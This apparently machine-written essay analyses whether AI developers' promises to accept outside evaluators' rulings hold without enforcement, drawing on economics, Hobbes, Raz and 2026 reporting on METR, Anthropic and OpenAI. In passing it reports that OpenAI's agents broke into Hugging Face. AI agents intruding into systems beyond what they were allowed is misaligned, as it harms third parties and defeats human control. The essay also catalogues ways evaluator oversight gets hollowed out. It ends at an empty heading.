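# Promising in advance to accept an outside evaluator's judgement, and whether the promise holds without enforcement

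## What is promised when an organisation agrees in advance to accept an outside judgement

A deference pledge is a promise to accept whatever an outsider later decides on some range of questions. For example, a company that develops AI models might announce that it will not release a model if an outside reviewer tells it not to. When it makes this promise, the company does not know which model the reviewer will object to, on what grounds, or how much money that model would have earned. The outside person or body is the evaluator, whether its title is reviewer, auditor, assessor or arbitrator, and its decision on a particular question is a ruling.

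Promises to accept an outside judgement are much older than AI. Merchants have agreed to abide by the decisions of their own tribunals, states have signed treaties to arbitrate future disputes, and companies have set up review bodies and promised to obey them. Often no court or stronger power was ready to enforce these promises, so whether they were kept depended on other things. In the autumn of 2026 several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. That promise leaves open whether a company must act on an evaluator's conclusions.

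### The parts of a pledge

"We will not release if the reviewer objects" leaves a lot unspecified, including who is making the promise. A chief executive's public remark commits a company less firmly than a board resolution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

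Who receives the promise also matters, because the recipient can normally release the promisor from it. If the company has promised only the evaluator, they can renegotiate in private. If it has promised the public, nobody in particular can waive the promise or is responsible for complaining if the company breaks it.

The promisor also agrees to a judge and a scope, which is the range of future questions on which it will accept rulings. A pledge may cover every model or only the largest, and every danger or only biological weapons. It also needs terms for what evidence the evaluator may see. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows evaluators the material and has them report reasoned conclusions. Readers of such a report cannot repeat the evaluators' work.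 The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, sets the standard at the access given to a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, with an exception for customers' data.

Evaluators seldom give a ruling as clear as "do not release". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, warned in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. A company can neither obey nor defy such a conclusion unless the pledge already specifies how to turn it into a yes or a no, for instance by naming a level of estimated risk above which the company will hold the model back.

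The action a ruling requires can be ambiguous too. "Release" might mean only sale to the public, or also use by the company's own engineers. Developers treat the two as separate steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* mentions both a delay to one model's full internal deployment and a pause in general releases. The pledge can also require notice, written reasons or a board vote for withdrawal. An organisation that wrote down none of these will find it easy to argue later that it was always free to leave.

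### Five grades of strength

Pledges to outside evaluators differ most in how much of the decision they move out of the company's hands. In rising order:

1. Access for the evaluator. On the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, as Reuters described them in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish.
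2. Freedom to publish. METR, on the highest tier, publishes without approval, although Anthropic may demand redactions (the removal of passages before publication) and METR may dispute them in public.
3. A duty to answer publicly. A company promises that within thirty days of each report it will state which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others.
4. Acceptance of rulings under stated criteria. A company promises not to release any model that the evaluator finds capable of guiding a novice through the construction of a biological weapon.
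5. Acceptance of rulings on open-ended questions. A company promises not to release any model that the evaluator considers too dangerous, for whatever reason.

A company that grants access, permits publication and answers every report changes what it and others know and what it has to say in public, but it still makes its own decisions. It transfers a decision only by agreeing to accept the evaluator's ruling, and only that agreement is a deference pledge in the strict sense. The plan put forward in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not go that far. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company with access to its staff and systems) would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess its models. None of those tasks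 includes deciding whether to release a model.

The grades rank what a company has promised, which is different from how much the promise will restrain it. A damning report from an evaluator who is well informed and free to speak could stop a release that a timid evaluator with formal power to block it would have allowed. Even the weaker grades require companies to give something up. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, fearing that trade secrets would leak, before Anthropic became more open in the negotiations.

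Stated criteria can also leave questions open. "Capable of guiding a novice" is a criterion, but someone has to decide how little the novice knows and how often the guidance must succeed. The vaguer the criterion, the more the company has in effect accepted the evaluator's discretion.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, described it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. In his standard form, the developer names a capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability requires, and promises to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. One attraction for Karnofsky was that people who disagree about whether great dangers are near can still agree on what to do if they arrive. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind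 and Anthropic had published frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they would have similar ones by early 2025.

The tripwire in his worked example is a model's ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy a model with this ability only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or keep the model.

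The promisor here can read all the terms before signing, and Anthropic's promise of November 2026 is even easier to read. According to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the company will wait 14 days after training each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research to improve later models. Häggström thinks the period is absurdly short, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. But Häggström and the company both know how long the promised wait is, which they could not know if Anthropic had promised to wait as long as an evaluator saw fit.

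Even so, someone must decide which models advance the frontier, and the quoted wording names nobody outside Anthropic. Every if-then commitment needs someone to judge whether its condition has been met, and that is usually the promisor. A company that gives this decision to an outsider has agreed to accept rulings under stated criteria. If it then drops the criteria, it has agreed to accept rulings on open-ended questions. A promise that depends on the promisor's own state of mind is at the opposite extreme. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, affirms that AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". No outsider could establish that this belief had changed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei expects that he would notice and then stop.

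### Advice and contracts

Most outside assessment of AI models is advice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, wrote in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that such assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes. An assessor may check the company's tests, attack the model with its own methods or supply expertise the company lacks, and the company then makes a better-informed decision. METR once disclaimed any larger role, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

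Only cases where the company thinks the evaluator is wrong can show whether it is deferring or taking advice. A company defers when it holds back a model it still believes is safe because it said it would accept the evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator convinced it that the model was unsafe, it has taken good advice. A long record of agreement between a company and its evaluator is therefore weak evidence of deference, since the two may never have disagreed about anything that mattered.

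An enforceable contract may contain the same words as a deference pledge, but a court can order performance of the contract or award damages. Parts of the relationship between a developer and its evaluator may well be contractual, and those parts can be enforced against the evaluator. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asked companies to limit their non-disclosure agreements and to protect evaluators against retaliatory lawsuits. An evaluator that leaks a secret may therefore be taken to court. The company may have broken no term if it reads an unwelcome finding and releases the model anyway.

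A pledge holds "without enforcement" if the organisation keeps it without being compelled by courts, physical force or fines. According to The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei now wants a government agency, modelled on the American aviation regulator, with legal power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. His proposal is a form of enforcement because developers would have to obey the agency.

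Without enforcement, an organisation may still keep its promise because of conscience, reputation or a self-imposed penalty. Conscience belongs to the people in the organisation, who may feel bound by what it said or refuse to work on a release that breaks the promise. Reputation matters because outsiders can go elsewhere. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had led them to choose Anthropic, and he says that rivals soon took an interest in the practice. A self-imposed penalty is one the organisation arranges beforehand, such as a deposit that it loses if it ignores a ruling. This penalty is not fully separate from enforcement, because whoever holds the deposit must actually pay it to someone else and may need a court's backing to do so.

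### Arbitration

Most of the vocabulary for such promises comes from arbitration. Two parties to a dispute choose a third person, or a panel, to decide it, and agree beforehand to treat the decision, called the award, as final. A mediator only helps the parties reach a settlement, which either may refuse. In ordinary commerce, courts enforce awards, and under the New York Convention of 1958 courts in most countries enforce those made abroad. Arbitration between states has usually had no court to enforce the award.

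Parties can agree to arbitrate before or after a dispute begins. A special agreement submits one existing dispute to arbitration, so each side knows what the dispute is about, can estimate what it would lose, and can help draft the question for the arbitrators. A general agreement covers future disputes of a certain kind, as when a supply contract sends any later disagreement to arbitration or two states sign a treaty to arbitrate whatever arises between them. Only the general agreement is a deference pledge, because it is made in advance. It may still need a special agreement to take effect, since the parties have to name the arbitrators and frame the question once a dispute exists. A party that regrets its general promise can obstruct both steps.

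Arbitration is an imperfect analogy for outside evaluation. An arbitrator hears two opponents, who each have a motive to reveal what the other would rather hide, and who usually both have a say in choosing the arbitrators. An AI evaluator typically faces one company, which chose the evaluator and holds nearly all the evidence.

### How a pledge fails without open refusal

A company that receives a ruling and publicly defies it has broken its promise in front of everyone. It has several quieter courses.

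An organisation can keep the scope narrow so that awkward questions never reach the evaluator. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. An organisation can also narrow the scope after seeing the question if its promise includes a self-judging reservation, a clause that lets it decide for itself whether a question falls outside the promise.

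A company can also choose an evaluator that is easily influenced. Even without corruption, an assessor that hopes to be hired again has reason to be lenient. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, and Mother Jones found that OpenAI in many cases approves individual members of the assessors' teams. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would rule out evaluators that a developer owns, that do other significant business with it, or whose pay depends on their findings.

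Even an honest evaluator can misjudge if evidence is withheld. OpenAI may keep information from Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Evidence can also be withheld from readers. Anthropic removed from METR's November report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR had seen that evidence, so its judgement did not suffer, but readers could no longer check the judgement against it.

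An organisation can reinterpret its promise, keeping the words but narrowing their meaning. Altman had spoken of employee-like access. In November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The company defends this by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This is a fair point, since nobody had defined the phrase, but it is also a reason to define such phrases at the start. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, but he accepts that even a well-meaning company finds full access hard to grant once it has intellectual property to protect.

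An organisation can escape its promise by delaying the evaluation, because a ruling against a release has little effect after the release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers decide when to involve assessors and how deeply. An evaluator can also run short of time. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

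Finally, the promisor can withdraw before an unwelcome ruling, and the wording of the promise sometimes makes this easy. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait "as an experiment", and a company can end an experiment at any time without breaking its word.

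## Why an organisation would bind itself to judgements it cannot foresee

Economists have described two situations in which an organisation gains by giving up an option, even though keeping it would let the organisation do whatever it would have promised, or something else if that turned out better. The organisation may expect to choose badly later, or other people may decide how to treat it now based on what they expect it to do later.

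### Guarding against a later change of mind

The usual illustration of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The economist Robert Strotz quoted this passage at the head of an early article on self-binding, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He considered a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over some period. At any moment τ, the person ranks plans by adding up λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t) over all dates t, where u is the satisfaction from consuming the amount C at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far off that date is. As τ moves forward, the weight on each date changes. Strotz showed that the person will keep confirming the original plan only if λ falls by the same proportion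 with every unit of delay, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k.

Strotz supposed that most people start out with differently shaped weights, which favour the near future too heavily. A manager might count this month's gains in full and all later gains at half. In January she values a gain of 10 in June at 5 and a gain of 15 in July at 7.5, so she prefers to wait for the 15. In June she values the 10 in full and the 15 still at 7.5, so she takes the 10. She has learned nothing new since January, and she could have predicted then that she would do this.

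A person who does foresee this can settle for the best plan that he will actually carry out, or he can precommit by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster adds other devices in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), such as delaying access to an option or keeping oneself from knowing that it exists.

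Strotz wanted to explain why people do not precommit more often. His answer was that they are uncertain what they will want or what opportunities they will have, and will give something up to keep their options open. This difficulty is acute for a company that fears releasing a dangerous system under commercial pressure. It would not want to promise never to release anything, and it cannot list the dangerous systems because nobody has built them yet. But it can keep release possible by giving the decision to someone who will see each system when it exists and will not be under the same pressure.

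### Gaining from what other people expect

Someone whose preferences never change may also gain by giving up an option. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who understands this accepts $16,000.

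The bet is useless unless the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling noticed that the seller might offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. A pledge that a company makes only to its evaluator has the same weakness.

The buyer in this story profits at the seller's expense, whereas a deference pledge is closer to what Schelling calls a promise, which makes possible a bargain that both sides want. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Without it, a corporation would struggle to borrow money or do business with anyone it might damage. Similarly, a developer that can convincingly promise to obey an evaluator may win customers, insurers or recruits who would otherwise stay away.

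Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a benevolent government with fixed aims runs into this problem. They give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Once the houses are there, its best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up paying for dams it would rather not have needed. It would have done better if everyone had been sure it would refuse to build them.

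Economists call this time inconsistency: the plan that is best at the outset is no longer best when the moment comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott locate the loss precisely in a version with two periods. The government chooses a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, the public makes decisions x₁ now and x₂ later, and S measures how well society does. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public's decisions respond to policy. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as settled and picks the policy at which

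∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government able to fix π₂ from the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the effect of the later policy on what people do beforehand. By the second period, people's earlier decisions, x₁, are fixed, so the government ignores this term, although it mattered when they were deciding whether to build. If those decisions do not depend on the later policy, the term is zero and the government gains nothing from a binding promise. Similarly, a developer gains financially from a deference pledge only if somebody treats the developer differently because of it.

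### A fixed rule or a judge

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. They also wanted the rules to be slow to change, and suggested, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years.

A rule is hard to write when nobody can describe in advance the cases it will have to cover. Monetary policy has this problem. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by creating more inflation than people expected when they agreed their wages. People learn to expect this, and the country ends up with high inflation and no fewer unemployed. A constitutional amendment could forbid surprise inflation, but the economist Kenneth Rogoff observed in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (1986) that its drafters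 could not imagine every shock to the economy or know how to respond to shocks that nobody had experienced. If they added a vague clause for emergencies, governments would abuse it. If they tried to spell everything out, the law might become so complicated that only the government would find it worthwhile to check compliance.

His alternative was to hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. After employers and workers have set wages, the legislature will sincerely complain that this banker keeps interest rates too high. It will still reappoint the banker, because people expect less inflation with that banker in charge. The delegation helps even if the legislature can later revoke it, as long as revoking it takes time.

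The delegate can be too strict. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, calculated that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight, since a banker who cared about nothing else would respond badly to large shocks. By this reasoning, a company should want an evaluator who worries about danger more than the company does but still counts stopping a safe product as a loss. Another option is to change the delegate's instructions. In the basic model of *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, a central bank with ordinary priorities and a suitably lowered inflation target does better than Rogoff's strict banker, because employment fluctuates less. A company could similarly set the evaluator's limit somewhat below the risk it is prepared to accept.

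Outsiders can also check a promise to obey a judge more easily than a promise to follow an elaborate rule. If a company promises to hold back any system that meets forty technical conditions, outsiders have to check all forty. If it promises to obey an evaluator, they need to know only what the evaluator ruled and whether the company released the system. This works if the ruling is public and is either a yes or a no, which was not true of METR's report on Anthropic in November.

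Schelling recommended leaving as little room as possible for discretion in threats, because two parties who would both suffer if one of them carried out a threat will use any ambiguity to avoid it. This seems to count against open-ended pledges. But he also suggested handing the matter to an agent whose salary or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the further consequences. Discretion does less harm when the person exercising it loses nothing by saying no, though that person may say no too readily.

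### A worked example

These invented figures show how much error a developer can tolerate. A new system is dangerous with probability 0.2. Releasing it earns the developer 10, but if it is dangerous, the release also costs the developer 5 and outsiders far more. An evaluator examines the system first. It wrongly stops 10% of safe systems and wrongly passes 10% of dangerous ones. The developer's partners, perhaps customers or insurers, will pay the developer 4 in advance if they trust it to obey the evaluator.

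If the developer ignores the evaluator, it always releases, because even a dangerous release leaves it with 5. It can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If it obeys the evaluator, there are four cases.

| The system and the ruling | Probability | Developer's earnings from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, passed | 0.72 | 10 |
| Safe, stopped | 0.08 | 0 |
| Dangerous, passed | 0.02 | 5 |
| Dangerous, stopped | 0.18 | 0 |

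The expected earnings are 7.2 + 0.1 = 7.3. Adding the partners' 4 gives a total of 11.3 if the organisation keeps its promise to defer, 2.3 more than under free choice. Outsiders also gain, because the chance of a dangerous release falls from 20% to 2%.

Suppose the evaluator rules against release, which happens with probability 0.26. The probability that it rules this way and the system is dangerous is 0.18, so the chance of danger after a stop is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Release would still gain the developer 10 − 0.69 × 5, or about 6.54. The partners have already paid, so a developer that considers only this decision will release a system that is more likely than not to be dangerous, even though it was right to promise not to.

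The partners have good reason to be suspicious, because a developer that took the 4 and always released would have 13. If they work this out, they pay nothing and the developer is back at 9, like the government paying for its dams. The developer could avoid this if it expected to deal with the same partners again, or if it had put up a bond that it would lose by disobeying the evaluator.

Obedience by itself leaves the developer 1.7 worse off, with 7.3 instead of 9, so a pledge is worth making only if the partners pay more than that. If the developer lost more than about 14.4 from a dangerous release, instead of 5, it would lose nothing by obeying, because it would hold back every stopped system for its own sake. The evaluator's advice would then be enough without a pledge.

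The developer's main worry is that the evaluator will stop safe systems by mistake. If the evaluator stops a share f of safe systems and the other figures stay the same, deference yields 12.1 − 8f. Staying unbound yields 9, so deference is the worse choice once the evaluator stops more than about 39% of safe systems. An evaluator who stopped everything would leave the developer with only the partners' 4. The same formula applies to a fixed rule that passes as many dangerous systems as the evaluator does. If such a rule, written before its authors knew what the systems would look like, stopped 40% of the safe ones, the developer would get 8.9, slightly less than it would get unbound.

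So neither side has to say beforehand what a danger will look like, but both need some idea of how often the evaluator will be wrong. For a new kind of system, that may be almost as hard to get. A developer that has seen an evaluator make only a handful of rulings cannot tell an error rate of 10% from one of 40%. It has less reason to worry about missed dangers, because it earns 5 from each dangerous system the evaluator passes, and so profits from these mistakes as long as its partners do not notice.

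### Whether an organisation can bind itself

The developer in this example is a single decision-maker who remains the same from the promise to the ruling. Elster came to doubt that organised bodies are like that. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he set out to characterise self-binding with examples from many fields of behaviour, and compared political constitutions to Ulysses' ropes. He noted then that it was debatable to speak of a society binding "itself", but later decided he had still taken the idea too seriously.

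The historian Jens Arup Seip criticised Elster's earlier book by remarking that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) finds this too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses tied himself to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears. A majority that writes a constitution may chiefly want to restrain its opponents or successors. Self-binding also may not hold, because a political body, unlike Ulysses, usually keeps the power to untie itself.

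Rogoff faced the same objection about central banks. A sceptic would say that the bank's independence is a "mere veil", and that the government will overrule the bank at once if it ever acts against the government's real interests. Rogoff took this seriously. He replied that legislatures move slowly, but added that this is only because some people gain from the bank's decision and use their right to stall. If the whole legislature wanted to reverse the decision, nobody would stall.

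Spinoza had a more hopeful answer, which Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* quotes. Kings usually instruct their judges to do justice impartially and to disregard even the king if he later commands something that breaks established law. Judges who refuse such a command are therefore still obeying his instructions. A chief executive could likewise tell the engineers who control a release to follow the evaluator's ruling, whatever the executive says on the day. Krzysztof Pelc, a scholar of international relations, likes to ask his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust (Pelc 2026, in a lecture also titled *Ulysses Unbound*). Homer's crew can tell fairly easily, because Ulysses had warned them that he would beg to be freed.

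One chief executive may make the promise, and a later one, who never agreed to it, may order employees to break it. Strotz imagined a similar problem in a family of brothers. The eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year he dies and the next eldest takes over. The head of the family knows that his successor will weigh everyone's interests differently, so he can either set up an irrevocable trust or favour the brothers he prefers while he still has the power. A company's leaders are in much the same position. Their successors inherit the promise after the company has used up whatever it gained by making it, and an investor may have bought the company specifically to sell the system that the evaluator has stopped.

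Seip's remark therefore fits many corporate pledges. A board may want to restrain its executives, or founders may want to restrain the investors who will one day outvote them. Outsiders can benefit just as much from such a pledge, but the people it restrains did not choose it and have good reason to cancel it once they are in charge. A later board can ordinarily reverse an earlier board's resolution, and can do so faster than a legislature can rewrite a central bank's charter. Rogoff's argument about stalling suggests that a pledge will last longer in a company where some of the people who want it kept can also delay its repeal. A company with a single controlling owner may have nobody in that position.

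## Whether a promise to accept an unknown ruling creates an obligation

It may be wrong for a later board to cancel a pledge even if it has the power to do so. Most people would say that someone who makes an ordinary promise is obliged to keep it, even when breaking it would benefit them. A pledge to defer to an evaluator is a harder case, because the promisor agreed to accept a ruling it had not seen.

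### Hobbes on arbitrators

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave arguments for both sides in *Leviathan* (1651). The chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* (Standard Ebooks edition) sets out the rules that reason recommends to anyone who wants peace. Hobbes argues that people who accept all the other rules will still quarrel about what somebody did and whether it broke a rule. Unless they agree to abide by someone else's ruling, they "are as far from peace as ever", so they must submit to an arbitrator. Nobody may judge his own cause. Anyone who stands to gain profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory is also excluded, because he has in effect taken a bribe and nobody can be obliged to trust him.

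In the same chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes holds that nothing is unjust until some power can frighten people into keeping their agreements. He also holds that an agreement is invalid if each side fears that the other will not perform. Later in the book, he writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", the line people usually quote against unenforced promises.

Hobbes's position is less sweeping than that line suggests. He imagines a fool who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes answers that keeping it is in the promisor's interest when a power can compel performance or the other party has already performed. He sets aside mutual promises that neither side has any security for. The developer in the earlier example is in the second situation once its partners have paid. Hobbes reasons that nobody survives without allies, and that a known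 promise-breaker keeps his allies only through their mistakes, which he cannot count on. But this is an argument from prudence, and it is weak where partners cannot detect a breach or have nowhere else to go.

Hobbes also argues that if a person's fault is enough to release us from an agreement with him, it should have been enough to stop us making it. By this reasoning, a company that knew about an evaluator's poor record when it signed cannot cite that record after an unwelcome ruling. Hobbes also distinguishes the person wronged from the person harmed. If a master tells his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant keeps it, the servant wrongs the master, although the stranger bears the loss. Similarly, if a company made its promise only to the evaluator and then releases a dangerous system, it wrongs only the evaluator, although the public bears the danger.

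### Doing something because someone decided it

A content-independent reason is a reason to do what was decided because it was decided, whatever the decision says. If an officer orders a soldier to dig a trench on Monday and to fill it in on Tuesday, the soldier has the same reason to obey on both days. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed this idea in his essay "Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons", which, according to *A Few Words on Authority*, he wrote under the influence of a younger colleague, Joseph Raz. Promises also give content-independent reasons, since "I promised" can be a reason to return a book or to attend a wedding. A deference pledge gives the promisor a content-independent reason to follow rulings, and each ruling is itself meant to be followed whatever it says.

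Raz explained authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) with the example of two people who refer a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should decide on the basis of the reasons that already applied to them, such as who had worked the land or who had paid for it. The decision then replaces those reasons. The two people should act on it rather than weigh it alongside the earlier reasons, because weighing those again would reopen the dispute.

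A promise to accept an unknown ruling works only if the parties can understand the ruling without reopening the argument. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) gives the example of two farmers who disagree about how to divide their land. If an arbitrator tells them to divide it fairly, they still have to decide what is fair, which was their original question. They could act on an instruction to divide it midway between the boundary fences. Similarly, an evaluator who tells a company not to release a system "unless it is adequately safe" leaves open whether the system is safe enough to release.

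Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, recounts Raz's example of a soldier who believes an order is unjustified. The soldier ordinarily treats the order as a reason not to act on his own view of the case. If he disobeys and turns out to have been right, his superior will have mixed feelings, because the soldier did the best thing but was still wrong to do it. Similarly, if a chief executive overrides an evaluator's order to stop and releases a system that proves harmless, the good outcome does not show that she was entitled to make the decision.

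An exclusionary reason may exclude only some considerations. If an evaluator rules on whether a system could help someone build a weapon, the ruling replaces the company's own opinion on that question, but not obviously its reasons about matters the evaluator never examined.

For Raz, an authority is legitimate, in the usual case, when people comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by working out each case themselves. Those reasons include moral ones, so the test for a company covers more than profit. The developer in the earlier example loses money on its systems by obeying the evaluator, but it also exposes outsiders to far less danger, which it has reason to care about.

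If the evaluator is the better judge, Raz's test already gives the company a reason to follow it, even without a promise. The promise matters most when the evaluator is no better than the company, or when nobody can tell which is better. Moore (2023) makes a related distinction in *Requiem for a Concept*. A weather forecaster who predicts rain changes what people should believe about the day, but not their reasons for or against a picnic. An evaluator who reports that a system is dangerous is like the forecaster, while one who says "do not release it" to a company that has promised to obey is like Raz's arbitrator, because the company now has a new reason.

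### When a company may ignore a ruling

Evaluators make mistakes, and a company would be foolish to promise anything if it had to obey every mistaken ruling. Raz nevertheless rejects the obvious exception for serious mistakes, because to find out whether a mistake is serious, the company would have to redo the evaluator's work and rely on its own answer. The company agreed to the evaluation because its own answers were less reliable or less trusted.

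He makes an exception for clear mistakes instead, and illustrates it with a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers added has a decimal fraction but the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though it may be off by very little. Another total might be off by thousands, and nobody would know without adding everything up again. A company may thus disregard a report that names the wrong system throughout. But if its own scientists conclude, after a month's work, that the evaluator greatly overestimated the danger, the company must still accept the ruling.

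Many real errors fall somewhere between obvious and hidden. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, calls such rulings suspicious, meaning troubling enough to make a sensible person look further. His example is the American health authorities, who early in the Covid-19 pandemic discouraged the general public from wearing face masks while saying that medical staff needed them. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic without medical credentials, pointed out the inconsistency in a newspaper article in March 2020. Spotting it took some thought but no medical expertise. A company might similarly notice that an evaluator had stopped one system and passed another that was nearly identical.

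Raz also rejected letting people follow their own judgement whenever they were confident enough. To see why, suppose, with invented figures, that a company's yes-or-no judgements about danger are right 70% of the time, an evaluator's are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34% of all cases, with the evaluator right in 27% and the company right in 7%. The company would therefore do better to accept the evaluator's judgement in about four out of five disagreements.

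Quigley replies that people often have extra information about a particular case. If the company knows something that raises its reliability to 95% for one system, while the evaluator's stays at 90%, the company will be right in about 68% of their disagreements about that system. To allow for bias, Quigley would let people disobey only when their confidence is above a high threshold, say 75%. His argument is sound for people who can estimate their own reliability, but less persuasive for a company that will make a lot of money by concluding that it has special information. The same bias affects both its judgement of the system and its estimate of how far to trust that judgement.

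Quigley reports that Raz later came to accept that a body has authority over a field only if there is no part of the field where the body can be known to fall short. The philosopher Adriana Placani (2021) doubts that people can recognise when an authority meets Raz's conditions. A company can reduce this difficulty by limiting its pledge to subjects on which the evaluator has shown some competence, and by reserving the right to send a suspicious ruling back once, with new evidence, for the evaluator to reconsider. These terms let the company use what it knows while leaving the decision to the evaluator.

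A promise also does not justify seriously harming other people. This limit will rarely affect an order to withhold a product, though it could if the product were a medicine that patients urgently needed. A company's promise not to release what the evaluator blocks does not oblige it to release everything the evaluator approves.

### The objection that nobody should surrender judgement

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that people have a duty to be autonomous, that is, to decide for themselves what they ought to do. An autonomous person may do what someone else tells him, but only because he has judged it right. Wolff concluded that no state could have legitimate authority. He thought that citizens who promise to obey whatever the majority decides are bound by the promise but give up their autonomy by making it. On this view, a company's leaders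 could bind themselves to obey an evaluator, but they ought not to make such a promise.

As Perry explains it, Raz replies that people can accept an authority and still think for themselves. The soldier may judge the order mistaken and say so, and he gives up only acting on that judgement. Wolff could answer that he objects precisely to acting against one's own judgement. But a person who has good evidence that she decides badly in some kind of case, and hands those cases to someone else, has used her judgement about how to decide. Turner (2014), in a master's thesis at Leiden University, builds on Raz's account to argue that authority and autonomy are compatible.

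This answer is convincing when the promisor has limited the promise's scope and can examine the evaluator's record. It weakens as the scope grows, because nobody has evidence of how reliable an evaluator is on questions nobody has thought of yet. Wolff's duty also belongs to individuals, and it affects people within a company differently. An engineer ordered to release a system they believe is dangerous faces a serious conflict of conscience, usually much more serious than if they were ordered to delay a system they believe is safe.

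### What makes a promise binding

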